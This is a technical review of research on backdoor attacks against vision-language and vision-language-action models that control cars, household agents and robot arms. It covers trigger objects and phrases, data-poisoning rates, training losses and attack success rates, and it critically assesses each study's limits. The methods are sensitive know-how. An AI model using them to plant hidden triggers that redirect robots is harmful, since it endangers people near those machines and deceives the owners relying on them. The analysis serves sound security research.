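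Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined a visual trigger with a verbal one in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to add graffiti to walls in nuScenes pictures and translated the question put to the model from English into Chinese. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the combination succeeded in every test on two sizes of DriveVLM, a model that answers questions about driving scenes.

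The graffiti contributed little to this. When it was the only trigger used in training, it had an average success rate of 30% on the smaller model and 11.67% on the larger one, across three poisoning rates. The translated question alone averaged 85% and 95%. On the larger model, adding graffiti to the translated question lowered the average to 90%.

An attacker would therefore need to influence the language of the question, which painting graffiti on a wall cannot do. A Chinese-speaking passenger might also activate the backdoor by accident, and the study reports no test of Chinese questions without graffiti on the model trained with both triggers. The test was digital. It was probably also small, because every success rate for an individual model is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test with only 20 triggered examples.

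### Planners that read a description

In some planners, software describes the scene in words, and a language model chooses an action from that description without receiving an image. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents several attacks on such planners. In one of them, BALD-scene, the trigger is a situation in the world. For example, a grey rubbish bin directly in front of the car makes the planner accelerate.

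To create the poisoned data, the researchers generated 42 scenes with a bin in a driving simulator and had GPT-4 describe the pictures. A language model then rewrote the reasoning so that it ended in a decision to accelerate. The researchers gave this false reasoning a distinctive form that cites an invented "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front". They also added 21 slightly different scenes with normal decisions.

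These measures made the backdoor much more selective. Without them, a GPT-3.5 planner accelerated in 94% of the scenes with the trigger, but the backdoor also activated in 96% of similar scenes where it should not have. With them, the rates were 78% and 12% for GPT-3.5, 86% and 16% for LLaMA2, and 36% and 2% for PaLM2.

For these tests, the researchers added the bin to written descriptions of nuScenes scenes. On a real road, a camera would have to capture the bin, and the software's description of the scene would have to include its colour and position. A description that left out the colour might not activate the backdoor.

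In a household simulator, any kitchen task triggered the backdoor, which was meant to make the planner put a knife on a bed. The attack succeeded 85% of the time. But six of the simulator's ten standard test tasks involve the kitchen, so a real owner would probably notice the attack on the first day.

In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put the condition into program code instead. Some robots rely on a language model to write a short program for each task, based on a few examples in its prompt. The attacker poisons some of these examples. If a user's request contains a certain word, the language model writes a program with a hidden defect, which takes effect only when the robot detects a certain object.

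The attacker uses a second language model to help refine the wording of the examples and a third to evaluate the resulting programs. The attack doesn't change the weights of the victim's model, so the hidden rule is in the prompt and the program. Liu and colleagues tested the method on robot planning and manipulation, and also report successful attacks on real autonomous vehicles.

### A knife seen from many angles

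A household robot turns around, looks up and down, and can approach a table from any side, whereas a camera on a car always faces the road from the same height. A knife on that table might look like a thin line, be half hidden behind a bowl, or fill only a few pixels from across the room. The robot could also first see the knife at any point in a task.

*BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) studied how everyday objects can redirect VLM-based agents in two household simulators. At each step, the agent receives the user's instruction, the current image and a written record of its past actions, and chooses one action. In the first simulator, the trigger was a knife, and the attacker wanted the agent to pick it up and put it on the sofa, whatever the user had asked for. In the second, the attacker wanted the agent to pick up a vase and drop it on the floor. Successful attacks took nine steps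 on average.

The researchers recorded agents completing ordinary tasks in rooms without the trigger. They also recorded agents working normally until the trigger came into view, when a simple program took over and carried out the attacker's plan. Fine-tuning a VLM on both kinds of recordings taught it the plan but not when to start it. One model, InternVL3-8B, activated the backdoor in 81.3% of tests where its trigger, a vase, was absent.

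Zhan and colleagues then added a second stage, contrastive trigger learning. They took the moment in each attack recording when the knife first appeared, removed the knife from the simulated room, and replayed the same actions. This produced two pictures with an identical history that differed only in the knife. For each picture, they trained the model to prefer one action over another by minimising

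$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(a^{+}) - r(a^{-})\,]\big) - \frac{\alpha}{n}\log p(a^{+}), \qquad r(a) = \log p(a) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(a)$$

Here *a*⁺ is the action the model should prefer and *a*⁻ the one it should avoid. *p*(*a*) is the probability that the model in training gives an action, based on the picture and the history, and *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*a*) is the probability given by a frozen copy made after the first stage. The difference *r*(*a*) measures how much more likely the action has become during the second stage. The logistic function σ converts the gap between the two actions into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The last term, with weight α, keeps the preferred action likely in absolute terms, and *n* is the length of that action's text.

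The preferred action is the first step of the attack when the knife is in the picture, and the next step of the user's task when it is not. The choice is between the same two actions in both pictures, so a model that ignored the knife could not choose correctly in both.

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the full method, with the result for ordinary fine-tuning first in each cell.

| Model and trigger | Attack success rate | False activation | User's tasks completed |
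|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, knife | 47.6% → 77.9% | 7.0% → 0% | 10% → 18% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, vase | 40.2% → 59.2% | 22.5% → 0% | 17% → 34% |
| InternVL3-8B, knife | 46.5% → 74.1% | 50.0% → 0% | 11% → 23% |
| InternVL3-8B, vase | 69.0% → 80.8% | 81.3% → 0% | 16% → 26% |

Zhan and colleagues summarise the improvement as a gain of up to 39% in activation accuracy, meaning the F1 score for starting the attack at the right moment. For InternVL3-8B with the knife, this score rose by 39 percentage points, from 0.562 to 0.951. The second stage helped most when attack data was scarce. With one attack example for every ten ordinary ones, it raised the success rate of Qwen2-VL-7B more than fivefold.

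The best agent completed only about a third of its users' tasks. Agents without a backdoor did no better, so the backdoor would not make a model less attractive to download. The attacks probably succeeded more often than the users' tasks because the attacker's goal was always the same.

The knife was also easier to find than it would be in a home, because that simulator draws a numbered box around each object in the picture. The simulator with the vase doesn't draw these boxes, and most failures there happened because the backdoor did not activate. The vase was sometimes too small or partly hidden. In a separate test with knives in unlikely places, such as bathrooms and gardens, the backdoor activated 92.3% of the time.

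The researchers measured the false-activation rate of zero in rooms without the trigger object, so it gives an attacker only weak evidence that the backdoor would stay hidden in use. Most kitchens contain knives, and vases of several different designs activated the other backdoor, so a robot with either backdoor might reveal it within hours. The agent also writes in its reasoning that it has seen a knife and that this "satisfies the KNIFE law", which would give anyone who read its logs a good clue to the backdoor.

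### A yoga ball that stops a navigator

A simpler attack makes a robot stop. He, Chen and colleagues (*Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor*, 2024) tested it on agents that follow instructions, such as to walk past the sofa and into the dining room. The agents move between fixed points in photographic scans of real houses. The triggers were a yoga ball, a wall painting and a door.

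The attackers pasted pictures of the trigger into the training scenes and taught the agent to choose "stop" whenever it saw one. This worked only 75% of the time with the yoga ball, because the network's internal features for the altered scenes were mixed up with those for ordinary ones. The researchers therefore also retrained the part of the network that processes images. One term in the loss made its features for a scene with the ball resemble the features of the word "Stop":

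$$L_{\text{anchor}} = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{ball}},\, f_{\text{stop}}\big)$$

On its own, this term drew all scenes towards "Stop", with or without the ball. The attack's success rate fell to 2%, and the agent reached its destination 40% of the time instead of 56%. A second term kept the features of ordinary scenes close to their original values, which restored normal navigation and raised the attack's success rate to 100%.

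Later training could weaken the backdoor. The attack's success rate fell to 73% after further reinforcement learning that rewarded only good navigation. It returned to 100% when the researchers added a reward for stopping at the ball and a penalty for moving on, but an attacker would need to control that stage of training as well to do this.

In the final tests, the triggers were real objects that the scanning camera had recorded in houses outside the training set. All three triggers worked every time on two kinds of agent. But the attackers had used photographs of those same objects in training, and they forced the agent along routes that passed them. Each trigger also had only 12 to 27 human-written instructions, expanded to between 52 and 117 with ChatGPT paraphrases. The tests did not use a robot, and a real one would see the ball from many positions between the fixed points.

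He and colleagues suggest that an owner could use the same method for protection, for example to stop a robot from entering a bedroom.

### A supplier's module in a robot arm

Many robot arms use a chain of separate models. If someone asks the robot to put the rubbish in the bin, a language model works out the steps and passes the names "rubbish" and "bin" to a vision model, which finds both objects in the camera image. Other software then moves the arm. *Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes TrojanRobot, an attack in which a supplier provides an extra vision-language module that sits between the language model and the vision model.

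The module receives the camera image and the list of names. Normally it passes the names on unchanged, but when it recognises the trigger, it alters them in one of three ways:

- Swap: it reverses the order of the objects, so the arm would try to put the bin in the rubbish.
- Stall: it replaces every name with the first one, so the arm has nowhere to move the rubbish.
- Redirect: it replaces the last name with an object of the attacker's choice.

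For the basic version, the researchers fine-tuned a small VLM on 270 examples, using photographs of scenes with and without a yellow CD. This version can only swap names. The stronger version uses a large VLM with a hidden instruction that describes the trigger and what to do when it appears. Its triggers were a blue block for the swap, a textured pen for the stall and a yellow CD for the redirection.

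In the physical test, a UR3e robot arm attempted 18 everyday tasks, and the researchers repeated the test three times. The first results column shows how many tasks the arm completed without the module, and the other columns show attack success rates.

| Vision model | Tasks completed | Fine-tuned swap | Instructed swap | Instructed stall | Instructed redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 35% | 15% | 17% | 33% | 19% |
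| MiniGPT-v2 | 31% | 9% | 24% | 43% | 0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 89% | 19% | 50% | 72% | 83% |
| Qwen-VL-Max-Latest | 80% | 24% | 48% | 74% | 76% |

TrojanRobot worked much better on arms that were good at their ordinary tasks, which makes sense because the rest of the system still has to find the attacker's object and move the arm to it. In simulators, the stronger version had average success rates of 86% to 90%. Liu and colleagues' attack through poisoned examples reached 84% in the same comparison, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 82% to 65%, while TrojanRobot hardly changed it.

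Like the household agents, the fine-tuned module was sensitive to viewing angle. It altered the names correctly in 42% to 43% of photographs taken at up to 30 degrees, but in none taken at 60 to 75 degrees, where a CD looks like a narrow ellipse.

A malicious supplier and someone who poisons training data face different obstacles. Poisoned data designed for one type of vision model may not plant a working backdoor in another. The supplier in TrojanRobot needs no access to the robot's training data, and the researchers used the attack with four vision models. But the customer has to install an extra module, and could discover the attack by comparing the names entering and leaving it. The version with a hidden instruction requires no training on poisoned data, so it is closer to a malicious program than to a backdoor in the usual sense.

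Ni, Jiao, Zhan, He and their colleagues also assume that the attacker trains the model and then distributes it. Their results do not show how well an outsider could plant the same backdoors by contributing a few altered pictures to a company's dataset.

### Older models and newer ones

None of the attacked models is a frontier model as of late 2026. Jiao and colleagues used GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2, and BadVLMDriver's two targets date from 2023. Even the 2026 graffiti study attacked small models built on the language model T5, with 235 million and 769 million parameters. The models in *BEAT* are more recent, but two of the three are small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

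The third model, GPT-4o, was harder to attack. Zhan and colleagues could change it only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which did not support contrastive training with images. Ordinary fine-tuning had no effect, even with equal amounts of attack and normal data. They attribute this to the model's safety training. After further training focused on the moments when the trigger appears, the attack succeeded 32.4% of the time with the knife and 55.8% with the vase.

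A more capable model can also help the attacker. Wang, Pan and colleagues compared several large VLMs as the malicious module in TrojanRobot, and GPT-4o was the best at recognising the trigger and altering the names as instructed. In that attack, the supplier chooses the model and writes its instructions, so a model that sees better and follows instructions more closely makes the backdoor more reliable.

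## Objects that redirect robot arms: vision-language-action policies

In TrojanRobot, the attacker changes the names that one model passes to another. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy has no such step, because a single model turns the camera image and the instruction directly into movements. An attacker therefore has to plant the backdoor in the policy itself, through its weights or training recordings.

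### Copying an operator

At each step, a typical VLA policy outputs seven numbers:

$$a_t = [\Delta x,\ \Delta y,\ \Delta z,\ \Delta r_x,\ \Delta r_y,\ \Delta r_z,\ g]$$

The first three move the robot's hand, the next three rotate it, and *g* opens or closes the gripper.

The policy learns from demonstrations. An operator steers the arm through a task, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, while software records the images and the operator's commands. Training then minimises

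$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid v_t, l, s_t)$$

where *v*ₜ is the image, *l* is the instruction and *s*ₜ is any other information about the robot, such as its joint angles. The loss measures only how well the policy copies the operator, not whether the operator did what the instruction asked. If the operator puts the soup on the floor whenever there is a mug on the table, the policy will learn to do that too.

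Most of the attacks below target one of two open models, OpenVLA or π0. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 real demonstrations. It divides the range of each of the seven numbers into 256 steps and outputs the numbers one after another, much as a language model outputs words. π0 generates a short series of movements all at once, starting from random noise.

The usual test is LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves household objects. The attacks use four sets of ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. LIBERO-Spatial varies the positions of the objects, LIBERO-Object varies the objects, and LIBERO-Goal varies the instructions. LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks.

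### Why the backdoor has to last

A policy runs in a closed loop. It moves the arm, the camera takes a new picture, and the policy chooses the next movement from that picture. A task may take hundreds of steps. If the backdoor affects only a few of them, the next picture may show an ordinary scene with the hand slightly out of place, and the policy may correct the error. The arm can also hide the trigger, and a camera mounted on the arm views the trigger from a new position at every step.

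A success rate that would be excellent for a backdoor in a classifier may be poor for one in a robot, which must act over many steps. If a backdoor had a 99% chance of controlling each of 200 steps, independently of the others, it would control all 200 only 13% of the time. Real failures are not independent, though, and the attacker's plan could still succeed despite many of them.

How long a backdoor must stay active depends on what the attacker wants. One large error at any point can make a task fail, and one wrong movement at the right moment can make the robot drop something. Giving the robot a different goal takes longer, because it must still find, grasp and carry an object competently from start to finish.

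*TMT* (2026), which presents a run-time detector for such attacks, illustrates all three on one simulated task, putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. With the BadVLA attack, the arm moves away from the objects. With DropVLA, it approaches one but opens its gripper. With GoBA, it picks up a box of toxic material instead. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) also lists gradual drift away from the correct path.

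### BadVLA: making the task fail

*BadVLA* (2025) describes an attacker who trains the policy on a customer's behalf and so controls the whole procedure. The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker retrains only the part of the model that processes images, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert f_\theta(x_i) - f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\rVert^2 \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \lVert f_\theta(T(x_i)) - f_\theta(x_i)\rVert^2$$

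Here *f*<sub>θ</sub> computes the features of an input *x*, *f*<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the original model, and *T* adds the trigger. The first term keeps the features of ordinary scenes unchanged. The second, weighted by α, pushes the features of scenes with the trigger far from those of ordinary scenes. The cosine similarity between the two fell from 0.98 to 0.21.

In the second stage, the attacker freezes the image-processing part and trains the rest of the model on ordinary demonstrations. The rest therefore never receives the strange features during training, and its output is erratic when the trigger produces them. The attack has no poisoning rate in the usual sense, because the attacker adds no false movements to the data.

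The table shows the share of tasks that OpenVLA completed in simulation. Each range covers the four LIBERO sets.

| Trigger | Type of trigger | Clean policy, trigger present | Backdoored policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block of pixels | Digital patch | 95–98% | 95–97% | 0% |
| Red mug | Simulated object | 93–97% | 95–100% | 0–5% |
| Red stick | Simulated object | 95–97% | 93–100% | 0–5% |

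The clean policy serves as a control, which many studies of other sensors lack. It completed nearly all its tasks with the mug or stick in view, so the objects alone did not cause the failures. All the rates are multiples of 1/60, which suggests about 60 runs per set.

The arm usually started out normally and drifted off course as its errors accumulated. Someone watching might take this for an ordinary malfunction.

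*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLA policies, repeated the test on OpenVLA and two other models. With either a digital patch or a simulated mug as the trigger, at least 93% of tasks failed in every set. Some of these failures are weak evidence that the attack worked, because one of the models, SpatialVLA, completed less than a quarter of the LIBERO-10 tasks in the paper's other tests even without a trigger.

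*BadVLA* also tested simple data poisoning, in which the trigger was paired with random movements. The resulting policies completed no tasks, with or without the trigger. DropVLA and GoBA both succeed with data poisoning, perhaps because their false demonstrations are consistent, so the policy can learn them without losing its other skills.

### DropVLA: opening the gripper

In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make a robot drop whatever it was carrying. Their attacker has no access to the model but alters a few of the demonstrations that a customer uses to fine-tune it. They called the attack TabVLA in an earlier version of the paper.

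The main trigger is a red circle digitally added to the top-left corner of the image. The researchers added it to recordings at moments when the gripper was holding something, and changed the recorded command from "closed" to "open" for eight steps in a row. The policy trains on overlapping eight-step windows, so changing isolated steps could have given it contradictory commands for the same situation.

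In tests with OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, the circle appeared as soon as the object rose above a certain height. The attack counted as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of simulated time. The attack succeeded 99.67% of the time with 5% of the demonstrations poisoned and 98.67% with 0.31% poisoned. The dataset has 432 demonstrations, so 0.31% is apparently a single demonstration. Without the trigger, the backdoored policies completed about 99% as many tasks as a clean policy.

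Words were much less reliable triggers. Adding "carefully" to the instruction worked every time when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but only 31% of the time on average when 0.31% was. The standard deviation over three training runs was 53 percentage points, which fits a backdoor that worked almost every time in one run and hardly ever in the other two.

The circle's position mattered far more than its appearance. The attack worked just as well when the circle was twice as large, 80% transparent or replaced by a triangle. But the success rate fell from 99.5% to 85.5% when the circle was in the bottom-right corner, and to 0.5% when it was in the centre of the image.

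This sensitivity may explain why the attack succeeded in only 20% of 200 trials on a real robot. The trigger was a real blue cube, which stayed in one place on the table but shifted in the image as the viewpoint changed. Xu and colleagues used a Franka arm running π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs its movements as tokens, and poisoned 4% of the demonstrations. They do not report how often the arm dropped things without the cube, so the 20% may include some ordinary accidents.

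Li and colleagues also report 20% over 200 trials for TabVLA, on the same kind of arm. The two papers share most of their authors, so this is probably the same experiment rather than independent confirmation.

### GoBA: a box that changes the goal

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that gives the robot a different task. The attacker contributes demonstrations to a dataset and does not need to know anything about the model that will be trained on it.

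Operators used a hand controller to record new demonstrations in LIBERO with a box of toxic material on the table. The instructions stayed the same, such as putting the soup in the basket, but the arm picked up the box and put it down on the right. With 10% of the data poisoned, there were about five such recordings for every 50 ordinary ones. The box was simulated, and the study did not test the attack on a real robot.

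A robot that freezes and a robot that carries off the wrong object have both failed the user's task, but only one of them has done what the attacker wanted. The researchers therefore graded the runs on three levels:

- Level 1, "nothing to do": the arm mostly stays where it is and touches no object.
- Level 2, "try to do": the gripper touches the attacker's object, but the arm fails to pick it up or to put it in the right place.
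- Level 3, "success to do": the arm completes the attacker's task.

The table gives averages over the four LIBERO sets. A few runs fit none of the levels, for example because the arm went for the user's object.

| Policy | User's tasks completed, no box (clean policy in brackets) | User's tasks failed, box present | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 95% (94%) | 100% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
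| OpenVLA | 80% (77%) | 99% | 3% | 37% | 58% |

The two policies look equally vulnerable if we count only how often the user's task failed. But the grades show that OpenVLA often reached for the box and failed to move it to the right place. Poor general manipulation skill is only part of the reason, since on LIBERO-Object the backdoored OpenVLA completed 93% of its users' tasks but only 63% of the attacker's. It had trained on about ten times as many demonstrations of the users' tasks.

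The choice of object also affected the result. In further tests on OpenVLA, the researchers used a simulated packet of cookies, mug and knife. The knife was the hardest to grasp. The arm completed the attacker's task with it only 25.6% of the time, but tried and failed another 59.0% of the time. A robot that repeatedly fumbles with a knife might be no less dangerous to someone nearby than one that succeeds.

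Zhou and colleagues conclude that the trigger's size has little effect, but this holds only if the attacker trains a new policy for each size. In that case, the success rate stayed between 48% and 55% as the cookies ranged from a tenth to one and a half times their normal length. With one exception, a policy trained with one size did not respond to the others. A real attacker would therefore have to use an object fairly close in size to the one in the poisoned demonstrations, or include several sizes in those demonstrations.

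Extra copies of the trigger lowered the success rate, which fell from 62% to 27% with three packets of cookies on the table. The arm sometimes swung back and forth between packets, or picked one up and then stopped moving.

With 2% of the data poisoned, or one false demonstration per task, the attack reached level 3 in 66.5% of runs, compared with 84.9% in the same test when 10% was poisoned. With 1% poisoned, only half the tasks had a false demonstration, and the backdoor worked only in those. DropVLA's backdoor transferred more easily. After poisoning on LIBERO-Spatial, it opened the gripper on LIBERO-Goal in 96% of the runs where the arm lifted something. An attacker who wants to replace the goal may therefore need false demonstrations for every task, whereas a backdoor that triggers a single bad movement can carry over to other tasks.

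### BackdoorVLA: an object and a magic word

Li and colleagues also developed their own attack, BackdoorVLA, which combines an object with a phrase. In simulation, they poisoned 4% of the demonstrations by placing a popcorn container in the scene, adding "\*magic\*" to the instruction, and replacing the operator's movements with those for another task. The attack counted as successful only if the arm carried out the attacker's whole sequence.

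They also trained separate policies with only the object or only the phrase as the trigger. The table shows average success rates over the four LIBERO sets, all with simulated objects.

| Policy | Object only | Phrase only | Object and phrase | User's tasks completed, no trigger (policy trained with both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 50% | 86% | 75% | 88% |
| SpatialVLA | 47% | 59% | 52% | 61% |
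| π0-fast | 42% | 55% | 48% | 76% |

The phrase alone worked best on all three models. Words were the weaker trigger in DropVLA, but they failed only when very little of the data was poisoned, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Li and colleagues do not report what happens when a policy trained with both parts of the combined backdoor is shown only one, so it is also unclear whether the backdoor needs both. Xu and colleagues tested this for DropVLA. Their policy trained with a word and a circle still opened the gripper every time without the word, but only 1% of the time without the circle, so it had evidently learned to rely on the circle alone.

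On a real Franka arm running π0-fast, the trigger was a blue cube together with the phrase. The researchers trained one policy to throw a piece of fried chicken in the rubbish and another to put it on a plate. The attack succeeded 50% of the time on average, while the arm completed only 60% of its ordinary tasks.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a backdoor can make a real arm carry out a different task. There is no real-arm result for the cube without the phrase, so it does not show that an object alone can do this. The attack as tested also requires getting "\*magic\*" into the robot's instructions, which is harder than leaving a cube on a table.

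The same study tested a printed adversarial patch, which needs no poisoning. The real arm failed 42.5% of its tasks with the patch, but the backdoored arm failed 40% even without a trigger, so the patch may have had little effect.

### FlowHijack: open drawers and wristwatches

Someone might notice and remove an extra object such as a toxic box or a blue cube. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead used ordinary features of a room as triggers. Some were states of objects, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. Others were in the background, such as a potted plant or a person wearing a watch.

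The attack targets π0 and relies on the way it generates movements, known as flow matching. During training, software mixes a correct series of movements *A* with random noise ε:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the correct series of movements. The model learns the direction from the noise to that series, *A* − ε. At run time it starts with new noise and follows the learned direction in small steps until τ reaches 1.

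The attacker controls the training procedure and adds a loss for scenes *o*⁺ that contain the trigger:

$$L_{\text{BD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \in [0,\,0.4]}\;\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o^+, \tau) - (A^* - \varepsilon)\rVert^2$$

Here *v*<sub>θ</sub> is the direction the model computes, and *A*\* is a false series of movements. *A*\* also replaces *A* in the mixture. The loss applies only to the early part of the path, which sets its general direction. The later part adds detail and keeps the movement smooth.

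In one version, *A*\* holds the arm in a fixed pose. In the other, *A*\* is the correct series plus a small constant offset, so the hand narrowly misses its target. Another penalty keeps the size of the model's output close to normal. Without this penalty, the arm's speed changed erratically.

An and colleagues poisoned 10% of the demonstrations, or five per task. They adapted BadVLA to π0 for comparison. The table shows how many tasks failed with the trigger present, as a range over the four LIBERO sets. The FlowHijack figures are for the version with the offset.

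| Trigger | Type of trigger | Adapted BadVLA | FlowHijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| White block of pixels | Digital patch | 95–100% | 87–96% |
| State of an object | Simulated object | 11–69% | 64–100% |
| Background feature | Simulated object | 12–71% | 67–100% |

Without a trigger, the FlowHijack policies completed 80% to 83% of the harder LIBERO-10 tasks and 95% to 99% of the others. An unpoisoned π0 completed 85% of the LIBERO-10 tasks and 96% to 99% of the others.

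BadVLA probably did badly with the subtler triggers because it has to separate the features of scenes that look almost alike, and a vision model normally learns similar features for an upright cup and an upside-down one. A policy backdoored with FlowHijack could still distinguish them. On LIBERO-Goal, at least 95% of tasks failed when the cup was upside down at realistic sizes, but only about 10% failed when it was upright or on its side.

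For the real-robot test, the researchers designed five desk tasks and five kitchen tasks, and recorded ten demonstrations of each with a Franka arm. If they kept the 10% poisoning rate, they altered one demonstration per task. The physical triggers were an open drawer, a marker with its cap off, a covered cup, a white bag in the background, and a person wearing a watch or a plaid shirt.

An and colleagues write that the backdoored policies "consistently fail" when the trigger is present, but they give no success rates for the real arm. They describe two runs in detail. In one, a white bag was in the background, and the hand hovered away from an ink bottle and missed it. In the other, a nearby cup had a lid on it, and the gripper closed just short of a bowl.

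Many of these triggers would often be present. The robot may have left a drawer open during its previous task, and a colleague may wear a watch every day. An operator who noticed that the arm kept missing by a few centimetres might recalibrate the camera before suspecting sabotage. The arm's own posture can also be a trigger, in which case the scene contains nothing unusual.

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, exploit the fact that many policies choose a series of movements from a single picture. The arm then carries out the whole series before it looks again. Each movement is a change from the current position, so errors add up:

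$$p_K = p_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}(\Delta_k + \delta_k)$$

After *K* steps, the hand is off by the sum of the small errors δ. For example, eight errors of 3 mm in the same direction put it 24 mm off, which could be enough to miss a handle. The attacker shapes the errors so that the movement has no sudden jerk. In simulation, the attack succeeded 93.2% of the time with less than 2% of the data poisoned, and the policy completed 95.3% of its tasks on clean runs.

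### After a buyer fine-tunes the policy

Someone who downloads a policy will usually fine-tune it on demonstrations from their own robot. If the trigger does not appear in those demonstrations, the training loss does not penalise the movements the attacker planted. The backdoor then weakens only if fine-tuning happens to change the weights it depends on.

*BadVLA* planted a backdoor in a policy for each LIBERO set and fine-tuned each policy on each of the other three sets. The trigger appears to have been the digital block of pixels. Before fine-tuning, the policies could not complete any of the new tasks. Afterwards, they completed 70% to 100% of them when the trigger was absent.

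The reported attack success rates after fine-tuning range from 71.2% to 100%, but these understate how well the backdoor survived. They come from the formula

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\; \Big(1 - \frac{S_{\text{with}}}{\hat S_{\text{with}}}\Big)\cdot\frac{S_{\text{without}}}{\hat S_{\text{without}}}\right)$$

where *S* is the share of tasks that the backdoored policy completes, with or without the trigger, and *Ŝ* is the same for a clean policy. The lowest rate belongs to a policy that completed 70.0% of the LIBERO-Goal tasks without the trigger, compared with 98.3% for a clean one. Dividing 70.0 by 98.3 gives exactly 71.2%, so the first factor must be 1, which means that the policy never completed a task with the trigger present. The same calculation gives zero, or at most about 5%, for the other 11 combinations.

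It is unclear how demanding this test was. The second stage of the attack already fine-tunes the model on clean data, with the image-processing part frozen to protect the backdoor. If the later fine-tuning also left that part frozen, it could hardly have removed the backdoor. A buyer who retrained the whole model might have more success.

FlowHijack's backdoor weakened somewhat when An and colleagues fine-tuned two policies on clean data for 10,000 steps. They again worked in simulation and used the state of an object as the trigger. With the trigger present, the task failure rate fell from 100% to 67.7% on LIBERO-Goal and from 73.3% to 55.6% on LIBERO-Spatial. Most of the drop came in the first 5,000 steps, so further fine-tuning might not have helped much. Without the trigger, only about 5% of tasks failed.

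An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou et al., 2026), which Xu and colleagues list in their comparison of related work, plants the backdoor before the model is distributed, in modules that fine-tuning hardly affects.

Backdoors planted only through poisoned data may be more fragile. Li and colleagues found that BackdoorVLA's success rate rose during training and then began to fall, probably because the clean demonstrations gradually outweighed the poisoned ones. The papers on DropVLA and GoBA do not test whether their backdoors survive later fine-tuning on clean data.

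### Shared demonstrations and shared weights

Robot data is expensive to collect because a person usually has to steer the arm through every demonstration. Few groups could record close to the 970,000 demonstrations used to train OpenVLA, so developers download a trained policy and public datasets and add a small number of their own recordings. An and colleagues needed only ten recordings per task for their real arm. With so few recordings, one bad one can be a noticeable part of a fine-tuning set. Zhou and colleagues point out that anyone who publishes a dataset or helps to collect one could carry out GoBA.

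Some of the poisoned demonstrations would be easy to recognise by watching them. In GoBA's, the instruction mentions soup but the arm picks up a toxic box. A person can check a photograph of a stop sign in a second, but a demonstration takes longer because it includes a video, an instruction and hundreds of commands. In DropVLA's videos, the only visible sign of poisoning is the red circle, because the researchers changed the recorded command and not the movement. *SilentDrift* describes its poisoned recordings as visually indistinguishable from successful ones.

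An attacker who shares the weights of a backdoored policy could spread the same backdoor to many different robots if many people download it. *FlowHijack* suggests that the attacker might advertise the policy as an improved version of a well-known one.

An attacker might not need to train the model. *FlipVLA* (2026) describes an attack that flips a limited number of selected bits in a finished policy's weights, so that the policy fails at its tasks when a certain object is in view. The attacker needs full access to the model but no poisoned data. A buyer could detect changes made to the file after publication by comparing its checksum with the publisher's, but that would not help if the publisher was the attacker.

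## A robot's own posture and footing as triggers

Most of the triggers described so far for robot arms were objects in a camera's view or words in an instruction. Robots also sense their own bodies (proprioception), and an attacker can put the trigger in those readings instead. The backdoor then activates when the robot stands, steps or moves in a certain way.

### What a robot senses of itself

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists the usual readings for an arm: the position, speed and torque of each joint, the pose of the hand, and the gripper's opening and force. A legged robot may also measure the force on each foot. The posture of an arm with six joints is six numbers, which reach the model separately from the camera images. Searching the images for strange objects or patterns would therefore miss a trigger in those numbers.

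The trigger may still leave a visible trace. Jung and Park (2026) point out in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* that a new starting posture also changes what the cameras record. But the images show an ordinary robot arm, which gives an inspector little reason for suspicion.

Models can depend heavily on posture readings. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. It succeeded in all 30 trials at that height, but in none of 60 trials with the table at 72 or 90 cm. A version without the posture readings succeeded in 47 of 60 trials at those two heights. The first version had apparently memorised which movements go with which postures, and a posture backdoor relies on the same kind of association.

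### An arm that starts in the wrong place

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) triggers the backdoor through a robot arm's starting position, by adding a small offset *t* to the arm's six normal starting angles. The attacker alters some of the recordings that a customer uses to fine-tune a policy, but knows nothing about the customer's model.

A large offset would look odd, and a tiny one would be hard for the model to learn. To find a compromise, the researchers trained a surrogate model briefly with each candidate offset and looked for the lowest value of

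$$O(t) = f_1(t) + f_2(t) + p(t), \qquad p(t) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert t\rVert^2 - \delta\big)^2$$

Here *f*₁ is the surrogate's error in copying the attacker's movements from the trigger position, and *f*₂ is its error in copying the correct movements from the normal position. The penalty *p* is zero unless the squared size of the offset exceeds δ.

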